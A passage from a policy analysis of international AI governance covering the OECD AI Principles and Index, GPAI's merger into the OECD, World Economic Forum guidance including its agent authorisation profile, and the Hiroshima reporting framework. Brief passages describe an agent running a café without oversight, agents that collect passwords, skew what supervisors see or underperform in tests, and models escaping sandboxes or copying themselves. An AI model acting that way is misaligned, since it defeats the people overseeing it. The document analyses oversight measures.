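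The Index's most important omission is the five principles for AI actors. The OECD originally wanted the Index to cover all aspects of the Principles, but the finished version focuses on the recommendations to governments, as did the OECD's first implementation report in 2021. The recommendations are easier to measure because governments keep figures on research and education. No comparable figures exist on whether developers manage risks properly or could shut down a dangerous system. A country could therefore score well even if its leading AI company ignored the safety principle.

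The Index also covers only OECD members for now, which excludes adherents such as Brazil and Singapore, though the OECD plans to extend it. The OECD says the Index is "not intended as a country ranking" and does not measure implementation in absolute terms. A country with a high score is doing well relative to others on the things measured, but the Recommendation may not be the reason. A rich country with strong universities would probably have scored well without it.

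### Conduct, and the United States since 2025

Some of the policies in the OECD's 2024 report do impose duties. Canadian federal institutions have to complete and publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Public authorities in the Netherlands must assess how their algorithms affect fundamental rights. The OECD did not report how many assessments officials had completed or whether any had led them to change or abandon a system. It noted that arrangements for monitoring and evaluating national strategies were still rare, which means many governments may not know either.

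The policies that the OECD counts as progress can include bills that never become law. It listed Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among its examples for several principles, but the bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

The United States matters most for frontier AI because it is home to several of the leading developers. President Trump's first administration joined in adopting the Principles in 2019. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. Nothing in the OECD Recommendation had required the tests, so the United States did not have to leave the Recommendation to revoke the order.

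The administration has since been critical of international work on AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House named the OECD among the bodies active in the field and complained that too many such efforts promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. A year earlier, OECD ministers had added misinformation and environmental sustainability to the Principles with American agreement. J.P. Singh, a professor at George Mason University, wrote in *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026) that speaking of global cooperation on AI governance had become "almost anathema" in Washington.

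Adherence to the Principles is a poor guide to how a government will treat frontier developers. The United States adhered both when its government required these developers to share safety test results and after it dropped that requirement. The OECD has no procedure for objecting when a government changes course in this way, and the number of adherents has not fallen.

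## What did the Global Partnership on AI achieve, and why was it joined to the OECD?

The OECD Principles describe how governments want AI to behave, but they do not help governments find out what the technology can do or where it is heading. Canada and France wanted a separate body of experts for that purpose, modelled on the United Nations climate panel. The body they ended up with, GPAI, ran applied projects with volunteer experts and little money. Its membership nearly doubled in four years, but its work attracted little attention, and in 2024 it merged into the OECD.

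### A climate panel for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tells governments what is known about climate change. Two UN agencies sponsor it. It had 194 member governments in 2010, and their representatives take the main decisions (IPCC, 2010). Experts volunteer to read the thousands of papers published each year and summarise what they show, but the panel does no research of its own (Bulgarian Ministry of Environment and Water, *About IPCC*).

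In June 2018, shortly before hosting that year's G7 summit, Canada joined France in calling for an international study group on AI. Government experts would work alongside scientists, companies and civil society, and according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the group "must be able to work independently". By December the two governments had named it the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence and proposed a mandate. In the version on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, the panel would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members" to help guide policy. This was in tension with the promise of independence, because a panel that writes what governments request has less freedom than one that chooses its own subjects.

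France took over the G7 presidency in 2019 and planned to launch the panel at the Biarritz summit. By May, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The United States had not expressed interest, and the launch was delayed until 2020.

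### Why the United States stayed out and then joined

In January 2020, the United States was the only G7 country still outside the plan for the Global Partnership on AI, according to the WIRED article *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020). Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told the magazine that the partnership could be "too heavy-handed" and would duplicate the OECD's work. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, replied that western countries needed common rules if they did not want AI used to control their populations, as he said China was doing. Parker's objection about duplication held up better than her worry about heavy-handedness, which seems exaggerated because the partnership's advice would not be binding and it would have no power over companies.

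The United States joined that spring, for much the same reason O had given. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), the White House accused the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to find and punish its critics, and said the G7 would launch GPAI "together with other democratic countries". Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition, according to the Daily Excelsior's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*.

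The fullest account of what followed is *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), Andrew Wyckoff's commentary for the American think tank Brookings. Wyckoff says that Washington also wanted to influence the new body from inside, and that it supported the OECD as host and the OECD Principles as the foundation. He attributes the change of name to American membership, saying the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. But WIRED was already using the new name in January, months before the United States joined, which does not quite fit this explanation. Canada and France may have dropped the old name to make it easier for the United States to join.

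GPAI's founders launched it on 15 June 2020. Its *Terms of Reference* (2022) still contained language from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). GPAI was to assess information "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", a phrase taken almost unchanged from the IPCC's principles, and to consider options for "adaptation and mitigation", which are terms from climate policy. But under the same rules, GPAI was also to concentrate on applying AI and leave "high-level AI norms or policy" alone. Its closest equivalent to a climate assessment was an annual report, which mainly summarised GPAI's own projects and added an overview of developments in AI.

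### How the partnership worked before the merger

| Body | Who belonged to it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial Council | Ministers or their deputies from every member | Met once a year, admitted members and approved themes |
| Executive Council | Officials from every member | Met three times a year, approved projects and budgets, appointed experts |
| Steering Committee | Six government representatives and six experts | Turned project proposals into a work plan |
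| Multistakeholder Expert Group | All GPAI experts | Reviewed results and wrote the annual report |
| Expert working groups | Experts on each theme | Proposed projects and carried them out |
| Centres in Montreal and Paris | Staff of two nationally funded institutes | Organised the experts' meetings and supported projects |
| Secretariat | Staff at the OECD in Paris | Served the councils and the Steering Committee |

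The partnership had four working groups. The Montreal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Japan later added a third centre in Tokyo.

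If the experts on the future of work wanted to study hiring software, for example, they had to propose a project. The Steering Committee put it into the annual work plan, and the Executive Council decided whether to approve it. At least three experts then led the work and sent drafts to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment. The whole expert group reviewed the result before it went to the Council. Governments could therefore refuse to start a project, but the experts alone were responsible for the final text, and each publication carried a disclaimer stating whose views it represented.

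The experts served as individuals for three-year terms. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), there were 100 to 150 of them, and GPAI asked each to work six to eight unpaid hours a month. That adds up to 7,200 to 14,400 hours a year, about as much as four to eight full-time employees work. Experts also had to pay for their own travel unless their government or employer did.

### Projects and members

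GPAI's experts began with the COVID-19 pandemic. In the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders asked them to investigate how AI could help countries respond, and a subgroup on pandemic response took up the subject. The working groups could also produce reports, software tools and datasets meant to help people apply the OECD Principles.

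Wyckoff writes in the Brookings commentary that there was "a dearth of useful outputs" from GPAI. He names no GPAI product that a government adopted, but he names several OECD products, including its definition of an AI system, its classification framework and its work on tracking AI incidents. The EU used the definition and NIST used the framework, so the OECD was producing the kind of practical material that was supposed to be GPAI's speciality. GPAI's projects may still have had users, since a tool could have helped one ministry or city without a commentator in Washington hearing about it. But GPAI wanted to become a global point of reference, and for that it needed users whom outsiders could easily find.

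Wyckoff considers diplomacy GPAI's clearest success. GPAI grew from 15 founding members to 29, comprising 28 countries and the European Union. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* shows that ten of the 14 newcomers already belonged to the OECD. The other four were Argentina, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia. Their membership matters because, before the merger, it gave them a vote in an international AI body that OECD members did not control through the OECD. Still, Senegal was the only African member, and most of the growth came from countries that were already discussing AI with each other at the OECD.

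### Three causes of trouble

Wyckoff blames GPAI's difficulties on the control that Canada and France kept, the lack of a stable budget, and a disagreement about what GPAI was for.

On control, he says the Montreal and Paris centres oversaw the working groups and their meetings, so the other members saw the partnership as belonging to its two founders and took little responsibility for it. Formally, though, the centres' role was administrative, and the Executive Council, on which every member sat, approved the projects and directed the centres. But whoever organises the meetings, hires the contractors and supports the experts has a lot of influence over what gets done, especially when the experts can give only a few hours a month.

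The centres also made it harder to raise money. Wyckoff points out that a government can easily fund an international organisation but can hardly ever give money to another government's institute. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. This left GPAI's finances uncertain, and staff kept leaving. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. By 2024 GPAI's members were contributing EUR 54,000 each to the secretariat, which would have come to less than EUR 1.6 million even if all 29 had paid in full. That total excludes what Canada, France and Japan paid for the centres, so the comparison is a little unfair to GPAI, but the members did not jointly control any of that money.

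The disagreement about GPAI's purpose probably did the most damage. Experts joined believing that they would recommend policies. Several governments, including the United States and some large European countries, insisted from the start that officials would make policy in places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI would supply tools for carrying it out. GPAI's own documents support this part of the account. The 2018 mandate said the work would "guide AI policy development", but the 2022 rules excluded policy and allowed only practical recommendations on how to apply AI. Experts who had read the mandate therefore had good reason to feel misled by the rules.

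Wyckoff is not a neutral observer. He directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation for more than a decade and oversaw the creation of its working party on AI, according to Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*. He retired in July 2023, according to the OECD's *Andrew Wyckoff*. The partnership he was judging had competed with his own department for experts and attention. He also misdates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies by a year. Documents confirm his account of the budget and the mandate, but his former job is a reason for more caution about his conclusion that joining the OECD would solve the problems.

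### The case for independence

Many of GPAI's members had wanted it to stay separate. In December 2023 their ministers promised to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". They recalled this promise seven months later in New Delhi, in the declaration announcing the merger (GPAI, 2024). GPAI had also required its publications to state that it was a separate entity from the OECD.

*Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* describes studies suggesting that bodies like the climate panel succeed when participants maintain a boundary between science and policy. A government can dismiss findings it dislikes as politics if officials appear to have written them. An independent GPAI could, in principle, have told its members that their AI policies were failing.

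Wyckoff sees the closeness as an advantage, because experts inside the OECD have a direct route to the officials who write its recommendations. Both arguments have some merit. Independence protects a report's credibility, but this matters little if nobody reads it. GPAI had too few resources to produce an assessment that governments could not ignore, so it gained little from its independence.

### The 2024 merger

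The immediate reason for joining GPAI to the OECD was that its hosting agreement was expiring. Canada, France and the OECD had agreed that the OECD would host GPAI's secretariat until December 2023. Members spent that year trying to negotiate a replacement and failed, so they extended the arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024. According to the concept note that GPAI (2024) prepared for its ministers, a working group of 18 members then met five times between January and May and arrived at two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a single partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name.

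The Executive Council chose the single partnership in March. It approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as consent. Such procedures normally allowed two weeks. Governments had already seen earlier drafts, but they had little opportunity to revisit the decision because the hosting arrangement was about to lapse.

The new rules changed the experts' position more than the governments'.

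| | Before the merger | Under the 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Government decisions | Two-thirds majority if a member objected | Consensus |
| Expert work under the GPAI name | The experts leading the project approved it | The Plenary of member governments approves it |
| Experts on the steering body | Half the seats, with votes | Seats on a group that takes no decisions |
| Ways to become an expert | Nomination by a member or by oneself | Nomination by a member or invitation from the secretariat |
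| Annual payment | EUR 54,000 per member | EUR 20,000, only for members that do not fund the OECD's core budget |

Because GPAI decides by consensus, any member can stop a report from appearing under its name. If the experts concluded that a leading AI company had poor safeguards, the government of the country where it is based could block the finding. The experts could still publish it under what the plan calls an "affiliated brand", after giving members three weeks to comment, but GPAI would not fund the work from its budget. Requiring consensus has some merit, since a government that has approved a report cannot easily disown it later. But it makes GPAI better suited to publishing findings that no member opposes than warnings about a particular country or company.

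The merger made GPAI's finances more secure. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the secretariat, so GPAI no longer depends on collecting a contribution from each member. The eight member countries outside the OECD together owe only EUR 160,000 a year. However, GPAI's budget is ultimately part of the OECD's budget, which only OECD members adopt.

### Since the merger

The merger immediately brought in the 16 OECD countries that had not joined GPAI. DeMello reported in *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* that the first Plenary met in Paris in November 2024. Ministers adopted a declaration in Belgrade that December, the latest in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*.

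Ministers met again in New Delhi in February 2026, and the co-chairs, Singapore and Korea, issued a summary. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined, bringing the membership to 46 countries. Saudi Arabia's admission is a marked change from 2020, when the White House presented the partnership as a group of democracies.

In the summary, GPAI (2026) listed its main projects:

- more data on national AI policies, computing capacity and investment;
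- easier access to the Hiroshima reporting framework;
- analysis of AI agents and other new developments;
- additional open-source tools for the OECD's catalogue;
- a toolkit to help governments design AI policies;
- a study of AI in agriculture and other sectors.

The policy toolkit comes closest to what GPAI's founders meant by practical help. Officials can use it to map a country's existing policies, set priorities and look up examples from elsewhere. GPAI planned to develop it with countries and regions outside its membership. The toolkit addresses governments' complaint that the Principles are hard to apply, but it is too early to say whether ministries will rely on it.

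The reporting framework has a more definite set of users, the companies and other organisations that fill in its questionnaire. In November 2026 the OECD began publishing analyses of reports made under the revised version, starting with *Inside AI risk management*.

Most of this continues work that the OECD was already doing. The policy database and the catalogue of tools predate the merger, and the G7 had already given the OECD a role in the Hiroshima process. The three expert centres reported to ministers on pilot projects, competitions and events for young people, which are useful but modest. Ministers praised GPAI for connecting research and policy, but the summary mentions no policy that a government changed as a result. GPAI's main contribution since 2024 has been to give eight countries outside the OECD an equal say in this work, which they would otherwise have received only once it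 was finished.

### Volunteers and voluntary funding

GPAI's reliance on unpaid experts does not explain its difficulties by itself, because the IPCC's authors are volunteers too. Their task suits volunteers better, since they assess research that others have already funded and published, and a finished report needs no maintenance. Datasets and software tools need engineers to build them and someone to maintain them after the project ends. The IPCC's reports also support negotiations under the UN climate convention, so negotiators need them, whereas GPAI's reports had no treaty talks to support.

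The upper end of Wyckoff's minimum, seven million dollars, is less than 2% of the OECD's combined budget for 2024. Part of GPAI's funding problem was that it asked its members for equal shares, so it could ask the United States for no more than Senegal could afford. The OECD's sliding scale lets it raise far more without driving out its smallest members. A future scientific body for AI would do better to copy that method, and to secure several years of funding before it recruits anyone.

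It would also need an agreed task. The International AI Safety Report, a separate review of the evidence by independent experts, has since shown that scientists can assess AI without also running applied projects. Reviewing AI research is still harder than reviewing climate research in one respect, because climate scientists publish most of their evidence, while much of the evidence about the newest AI models stays inside the companies that build them. Volunteer reviewers have no right to see it.

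## What has the World Economic Forum done on AI, and whom does it answer to?

Unlike GPAI, the World Economic Forum has plenty of money, and it can borrow staff from companies and governments. It has used them to write guidance on how public bodies should buy AI and how organisations should control AI agents. Companies that sell AI helped to write this guidance. Some governments have taken it up, but there is very little evidence about its effects.

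### How the Forum produces guidance

The Forum rarely writes its AI publications alone. A company or government department lends it an employee, known as a fellow, who works alongside Forum staff. A consultancy may join as a "knowledge partner". Together they hold workshops with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups, publish a toolkit or report, and look for governments willing to try it out.

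Much of the testing goes through affiliated centres in individual countries, which the Forum calls Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. In Brazil, for example, an official seconded to the Forum by the São Paulo State Attorney-General's Office became a lead author on the Forum's paper about two Brazilian pilots. The Brazilian centre's executive committee included people from government ministries and from Meta, Qualcomm and AstraZeneca.

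This is a cheap way to get practical knowledge, since few governments employ many people who have bought or built AI systems. But some of those who provide it also sell technology or advice to governments.

### The AI procurement guidelines

The Forum's guidance on buying AI is one of its few AI products whose users outsiders can trace. Fellows from the UK government's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte and the software company Salesforce worked on it with Forum staff. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines*, the work took ten months and also involved Splunk, another software company. The result, the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), contains ten guidelines, a workbook and a risk assessment tool.

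Suppose a ministry wants software to rank job applicants. Under the guidelines, its officials should:

- describe the problem they want to solve, not a particular product, and stay open to a solution without AI;
- assess the risks before inviting bids, and give someone the authority to stop the project;
- check what data they have, tell bidders about its known flaws and ask how they would deal with them;
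- put together a team with legal, technical and other skills;
- require open licensing terms, so that the ministry can change supplier later;
- keep testing the software for as long as they use it.

The toolkit recommends matching the effort to the risk. It treats spam filters as low-risk and hiring software as needing close attention because it could discriminate.

The UK government then published its own version, *Guidelines for AI procurement*, in which the Office for AI credits the Forum's project with starting the work. This version also has ten guidelines, aimed mainly at central government departments, and includes a warning against "black box" algorithms that officials cannot interpret. Verdict, a technology news site, reported that the business department, the Food Standards Agency and NHSX, then the health service's technology unit, had used the Forum's toolkit. The Crown Commercial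 Service, the UK's central purchasing agency, has since told public bodies to become familiar with the government's guidelines before buying AI.

British officials adopted the Forum's work, and its influence on them is easier to trace through documents than most of the OECD's influence on national strategies. It is much harder to find out whether departments bought better or fairer systems as a result.

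The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) reviewed the toolkit two years after its publication. By then there had been pilots in the United Kingdom, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil. The São Paulo metro had used some of the guidelines to buy a system that detects track faults with cameras and sensors. It set up an independent board of specialists to assess the project's risks and, according to the Forum, carried out Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment. A large public hospital in the same city had reorganised its departments and begun connecting more than 60 computer systems. Both organisations changed their practices, although the hospital was mostly preparing its data for AI.

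The Forum acknowledged that more evidence was needed on whether government purchasing makes the AI market more ethical, and it proposed indicators for future pilots. Many count activities, such as workshops, media publications and presentations. Others are more useful, such as how many of the guidelines officials applied in a call for bids and how often they would audit the model. But none measures outcomes for the people affected, such as whether hiring software treated women fairly.

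The review also revealed a gap in the approach. Procurement rules do not cover AI tools that government bodies build themselves unless a government extends the rules to include them, as the Forum recommended. A Brazilian transparency group had found 44 AI tools in the country's public sector, and government bodies had built at least 33 of them.

Outside research on the UK is discouraging, though it does not test the guidelines directly. *Buying AI* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy on purchasing AI and data-driven systems. It found that local councils had no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents used more than 50 terms for benefits to society, sometimes interchangeably. Another voluntary toolkit could add to that confusion, even if its contents were sensible.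 The University of Bristol briefing *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* pointed out that no UK regulator had the specific job of monitoring how public bodies adopt AI, so a regulator would have been unlikely to challenge an official who skipped the Forum's risk assessment.

### From the AI Governance Alliance to the AI Global Alliance

The Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance in June 2023, following a summit on responsible AI. The alliance had three workstreams, on safe systems, responsible use in business, and regulation, according to *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*, a notice from the Technical University of Munich. IBM and the consultancy Accenture were knowledge partners. The Forum's early description included "developing safeguards against worst-case scenarios" among the alliance's aims.

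On 18 January 2024, during the Davos meeting, the alliance published three briefing papers with IBM Consulting and Accenture. Pharmaceutical Technology, a trade publication, reported that the alliance wanted governments, companies and local communities to work together on a framework for advanced AI. The alliance also called for better data, more computing power and help adapting large models to local needs. It warned that advanced AI could widen the gap between countries with access to it and those without.

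The Forum has since renamed the body the AI Global Alliance, keeping the abbreviation AIGA but dropping the word "governance". It was using the new name by May 2026, and its timeline now uses it even for the 2023 launch. The Forum's *AI Global Alliance* page describes the mission as advancing "responsible and impactful AI adoption" to transform industries, make countries more competitive, improve governance and encourage innovation. Seven workstreams have replaced the original three.

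| 2023 workstream | Closest current workstreams | Current aim |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Systems and Technologies | Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities | Technical safeguards and agreed practices for agents and other advanced systems |
| Responsible Applications and Transformation | AI Transformation of Industries; AI-First Enterprises; MINDS | Spreading AI through industry, studying companies organised around AI, and giving recognition to successful uses |
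| Resilient Governance and Regulation | Resilient AI Governance and Regulation | Helping officials turn principles into practice |
| None | AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration; AI and Energy | Investment and access to AI across regions; energy demand and efficiency |

In 2023, one of the alliance's three workstreams was about business use. Now three of its seven are, and another is about national competitiveness. Its publications have shifted in the same direction. Of the seven reports the World Economic Forum lists for the first half of 2026, only one is mainly about controlling AI systems. The titles of the others refer to adoption, investment, infrastructure and reorganising companies.

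The Forum's workstream on advanced systems is now mostly about putting agents to use. The only publication on the Forum's *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities* page is a playbook for organisations that deploy them. This change of emphasis does not mean that the Forum has abandoned safety. Companies that adopt AI need to know how to control it, and the workstream still brings together chief scientists and AI developers.

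### The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile

That playbook, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), was co-written with the consultancy Capgemini and is the last of three reports on agents. The previous report, from November 2025, proposed an "agent card" that describes what an agent does and how it behaves (World Economic Forum, 2025). The card does not cover what an organisation allows the agent to do, so the new playbook adds the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written record of what one agent may do in one particular job, who is responsible for it and how the organisation enforces the limits. An organisation that uses the same agent for two jobs would need two profiles.

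In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, the Forum's Audrey Duet (2026) illustrates the problem with Mona, an AI agent that ran a small café in Stockholm. The startup Andon Labs created Mona to see what would happen if an agent ran a business without human oversight. Mona handled prices, stock, suppliers and hiring. It also ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed.

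Mona had no ACAP. The last column of this table shows how a café owner might fill one in.

| Section of the profile | What it records | Possible entry for Mona |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's task, its limits and who is responsible | Buy ingredients for the current menu; the café manager is responsible |
| B. Operating context | The people, systems, data and countries involved | Suppliers' websites, stock list, payment account, Swedish law |
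| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do alone, with approval or never | Small orders alone; large or unusual orders with approval; loans never |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of enforcing those limits | The payment system blocks large orders until the manager approves them |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests the agent must pass before release or before gaining more power | Practice orders from simulated suppliers; a higher limit only after good results |
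| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent did, what went wrong and what changed | A record of every order, and an alert when unused stock builds up |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent and when they will review it | Approval from the manager and whoever is responsible for risk; a new review before Mona hires anyone |

The organisation completes the profile in three phases. First, it designs the agent's role, limits and tests. Then it builds the controls, tries the agent in a sandbox (a test environment where it cannot do lasting damage) and obtains the approvals for release. After release, it monitors the agent and revises the profile. The agent cannot leave either of the first two phases until the relevant sections of the profile are complete and the responsible people have approved them.

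Section D matters most for safety. A payment system that blocks large orders works even if Mona misjudges what is sensible, whereas an instruction to order sensibly relies on Mona's judgement. A limit on each order would not stop a long series of small ones, so the owner would also want a cap on total spending, which the playbook suggests organisations consider.

The playbook covers much more than ordinary business mistakes. It recommends that organisations watch for agents that collect passwords, try to influence what their supervisors see or deliberately underperform in tests, and immediately contain and investigate any they find. It also covers the weaknesses of human oversight. Supervisors get tired, agents act faster than people can check, and reviewers may start to approve whatever the agent recommends. These are real concerns about frontier systems, and the OECD Principles contain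 nothing as specific.

But the ACAP is a record that an organisation keeps about itself. Its own managers, engineers and lawyers decide how risky the agent is, which tests it must pass and whether it has passed them. They do not have to show the profile to a regulator or an outside auditor, although it could help them demonstrate compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act. The playbook contains no completed profile and no results from an organisation that has used one, so readers cannot yet tell from it whether the method prevents failures.

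The ACAP also does little about the period before release, when a developer is training and testing a model. An organisation tests its agent in a sandbox before giving final approval, which is safe only if the agent cannot escape the sandbox. A profile for the finished product would come too late to stop a model escaping from the developer's test environment.

### The Global Risks Report

The Forum also tries to find out how worried influential people are about AI. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th of 33 risks over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two periods.

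The rankings come from a World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,300 people, whom it describes as leaders and experts. The results show what respondents feared in aggregate, not the probability of any event. Someone who knows a great deal about trade or the climate may also know little about frontier AI.

The survey also ranked AI eighth among the risks for 2026 itself, but that ranking measures something different from the two-year one, where AI came 30th. For 2026, the Forum counted how many respondents chose each risk as the top one, and only 4%, or roughly 50 people, chose AI. For the longer periods, it compared severity scores.

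The Forum suggests that respondents either saw harm from AI as fairly distant or regarded it as part of other risks, such as disinformation and war. The second explanation is plausible because the categories overlap. A respondent could count an AI-enabled attack on a power grid under AI, cyber insecurity or disruption to critical infrastructure. The AI category also combines job losses with loss of human control. The low two-year ranking is therefore weak evidence that frontier risks are far away, and the high ten-year ranking offers little guidance on which of them to prepare for.

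### Corporate influence and accountability

Companies help write the Forum's guidance about their own products, which is the obvious objection to its method. Staff from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business contributed to the ACAP playbook. Capgemini advises companies on adopting AI, so it could gain customers from a playbook that makes adoption feel safer. In the procurement toolkit, the Forum told governments that sensible rules could "open new markets for companies". The toolkit also presents Google's review of its own celebrity-recognition software, done with a human rights organisation, as an example of how to assess risks.

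A company can benefit from this through the choice of subject, without inserting a false claim. The playbook makes the organisation that deploys an agent accountable for what the agent does in its work, while developers have to document their systems and help build the controls. The playbook warns that a single flaw in a model could affect every agent built on it, and concludes that customers should authorise and monitor each agent separately. That is good advice for customers, but one could equally conclude that developers should fix such flaws before selling the model, or let outsiders check for them.

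There is also evidence that companies do not simply dictate what the Forum publishes. The procurement guidelines recommend open licences and a willingness to consider products without AI, neither of which suits a supplier that wants to lock in its customers. The playbook's contributors also include academics and people from civil society groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Company influence probably affects which questions the Forum asks more than the answers it gives.

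Accountability is a more serious problem. The Forum's managers answer to its trustees, several of whom run large companies, and its income depends heavily on corporate partners who can leave if they are dissatisfied. The Swiss state supervises the Forum as a foundation, but mainly to ensure that it uses its assets for its stated purpose, not to judge its advice on AI. A job applicant rejected by badly chosen software has no vote at the Forum and no claim against it. The OECD is distant from such people too, but voters can replace most of the governments that control it.

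Readers cannot easily tell who endorses a particular Forum publication, because the Forum states in its standard disclaimer that the findings do not necessarily represent its own views or those of all its members and partners. A company can therefore help write a publication and gain some credit for it without following its recommendations.

The Forum's defenders can reply that no other venue brings competing companies and ministers together so early. The playbook's contributors include staff of the Chinese companies Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance as well as the American ones. Ministers seem to value the contact. The United Arab Emirates' AI minister called the alliance "instrumental" in making the benefits of AI widely available, according to the Indian newspaper DT Next, although the UAE works with the alliance and so has an interest in praising it.

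Singapore provides better evidence. Its government published a framework for governing AI agents by January 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026) describes it as building on guidance the Forum issued in November 2025. The Forum's playbook in turn cites Singapore's framework. The Forum's guidance gave officials who had none on agents a starting point, almost certainly sooner than a formal negotiation between governments would have.

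The Forum is not the only body that can do this. The United Kingdom brought ministers and leading AI companies together at its 2023 summit, and China took part. The Forum also does not reach every important developer. Anthropic, for example, is not listed among the playbook's contributors. Bringing rivals together helps safety only if they tell each other or do something they otherwise would not have.

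The Forum could test this without new legal powers by asking each company that contributed to the playbook to report publicly, a year later, whether it uses the ACAP for its own agents and what it found.

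## Does the Hiroshima reporting framework reveal or change what frontier developers do?

The OECD's work reaches frontier developers most directly through its public questionnaire on the G7's voluntary Hiroshima Code of Conduct. Several of the largest developers have answered it, but their reports describe policies in general terms and contain little that an outsider could check. Filling in the questionnaire seems to help some organisations organise their own procedures. There is no published evidence that it led a frontier developer to adopt a stronger safeguard.

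### The Code's 11 actions

The G7 issued the Code in October 2023 for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems". Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, they should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with the help of independent outside testing;
2. look for and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
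3. publish what their systems can do, where they fail and what people should use them for;
4. work towards sharing information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers;
5. adopt and publish policies for governing AI and managing its risks;
6. protect model weights and other assets against outsiders and disloyal staff;
7. help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks;
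8. give priority to research that reduces risks;
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease;
10. contribute to international technical standards;
11. manage the quality of their data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The Code is much more specific about frontier risks than the OECD Principles. Under action 1, developers should consider whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attack computer systems or interfere with critical infrastructure. They should also consider whether a model could copy itself, like the agent in the earlier example that spread to other people's machines. Developers should test for these risks in secure environments and at several points, especially before release.

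The Code contains no thresholds. Under it, developers should not build or release systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but each developer decides which risks are substantial. Action 4 sets no deadline for reporting an incident, and developers need to share information only "as appropriate". The G7 meant the Code to guide companies while governments worked on more lasting rules, and promised to develop ways to monitor whether companies follow it.

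### The first questionnaire

A G7 working group asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code, according to the British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and launched the finished version at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contained 39 questions in seven themes.

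| Theme | Questions | Example of what organisations had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How they test whether a system is fit to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How they protect unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether they publish the results of safety tests |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether they report incidents publicly |
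| Content authentication | 2 | Whether they label or watermark AI-generated content |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What research they do on security, fairness and similar subjects |
| Advancing human and global interests | 4 | How they support digital education |

The questionnaire is vaguer than the Code on the most severe dangers. None of its 39 questions mentions weapons or self-replication. The first lets each organisation describe its own way of classifying risks, so a developer could answer every question without revealing whether it had ever tested a model's ability to copy itself.

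Only organisations based in an OECD country, a GPAI member country or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD Recommendation may report, so Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not eligible. The G7's "Friends Group" of 57 countries backs the Hiroshima principles, but at the start of 2026 organisations from 13 of them, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, could not report either.

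According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check only that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the safeguards effective. The organisation itself must attest that its answers are accurate.

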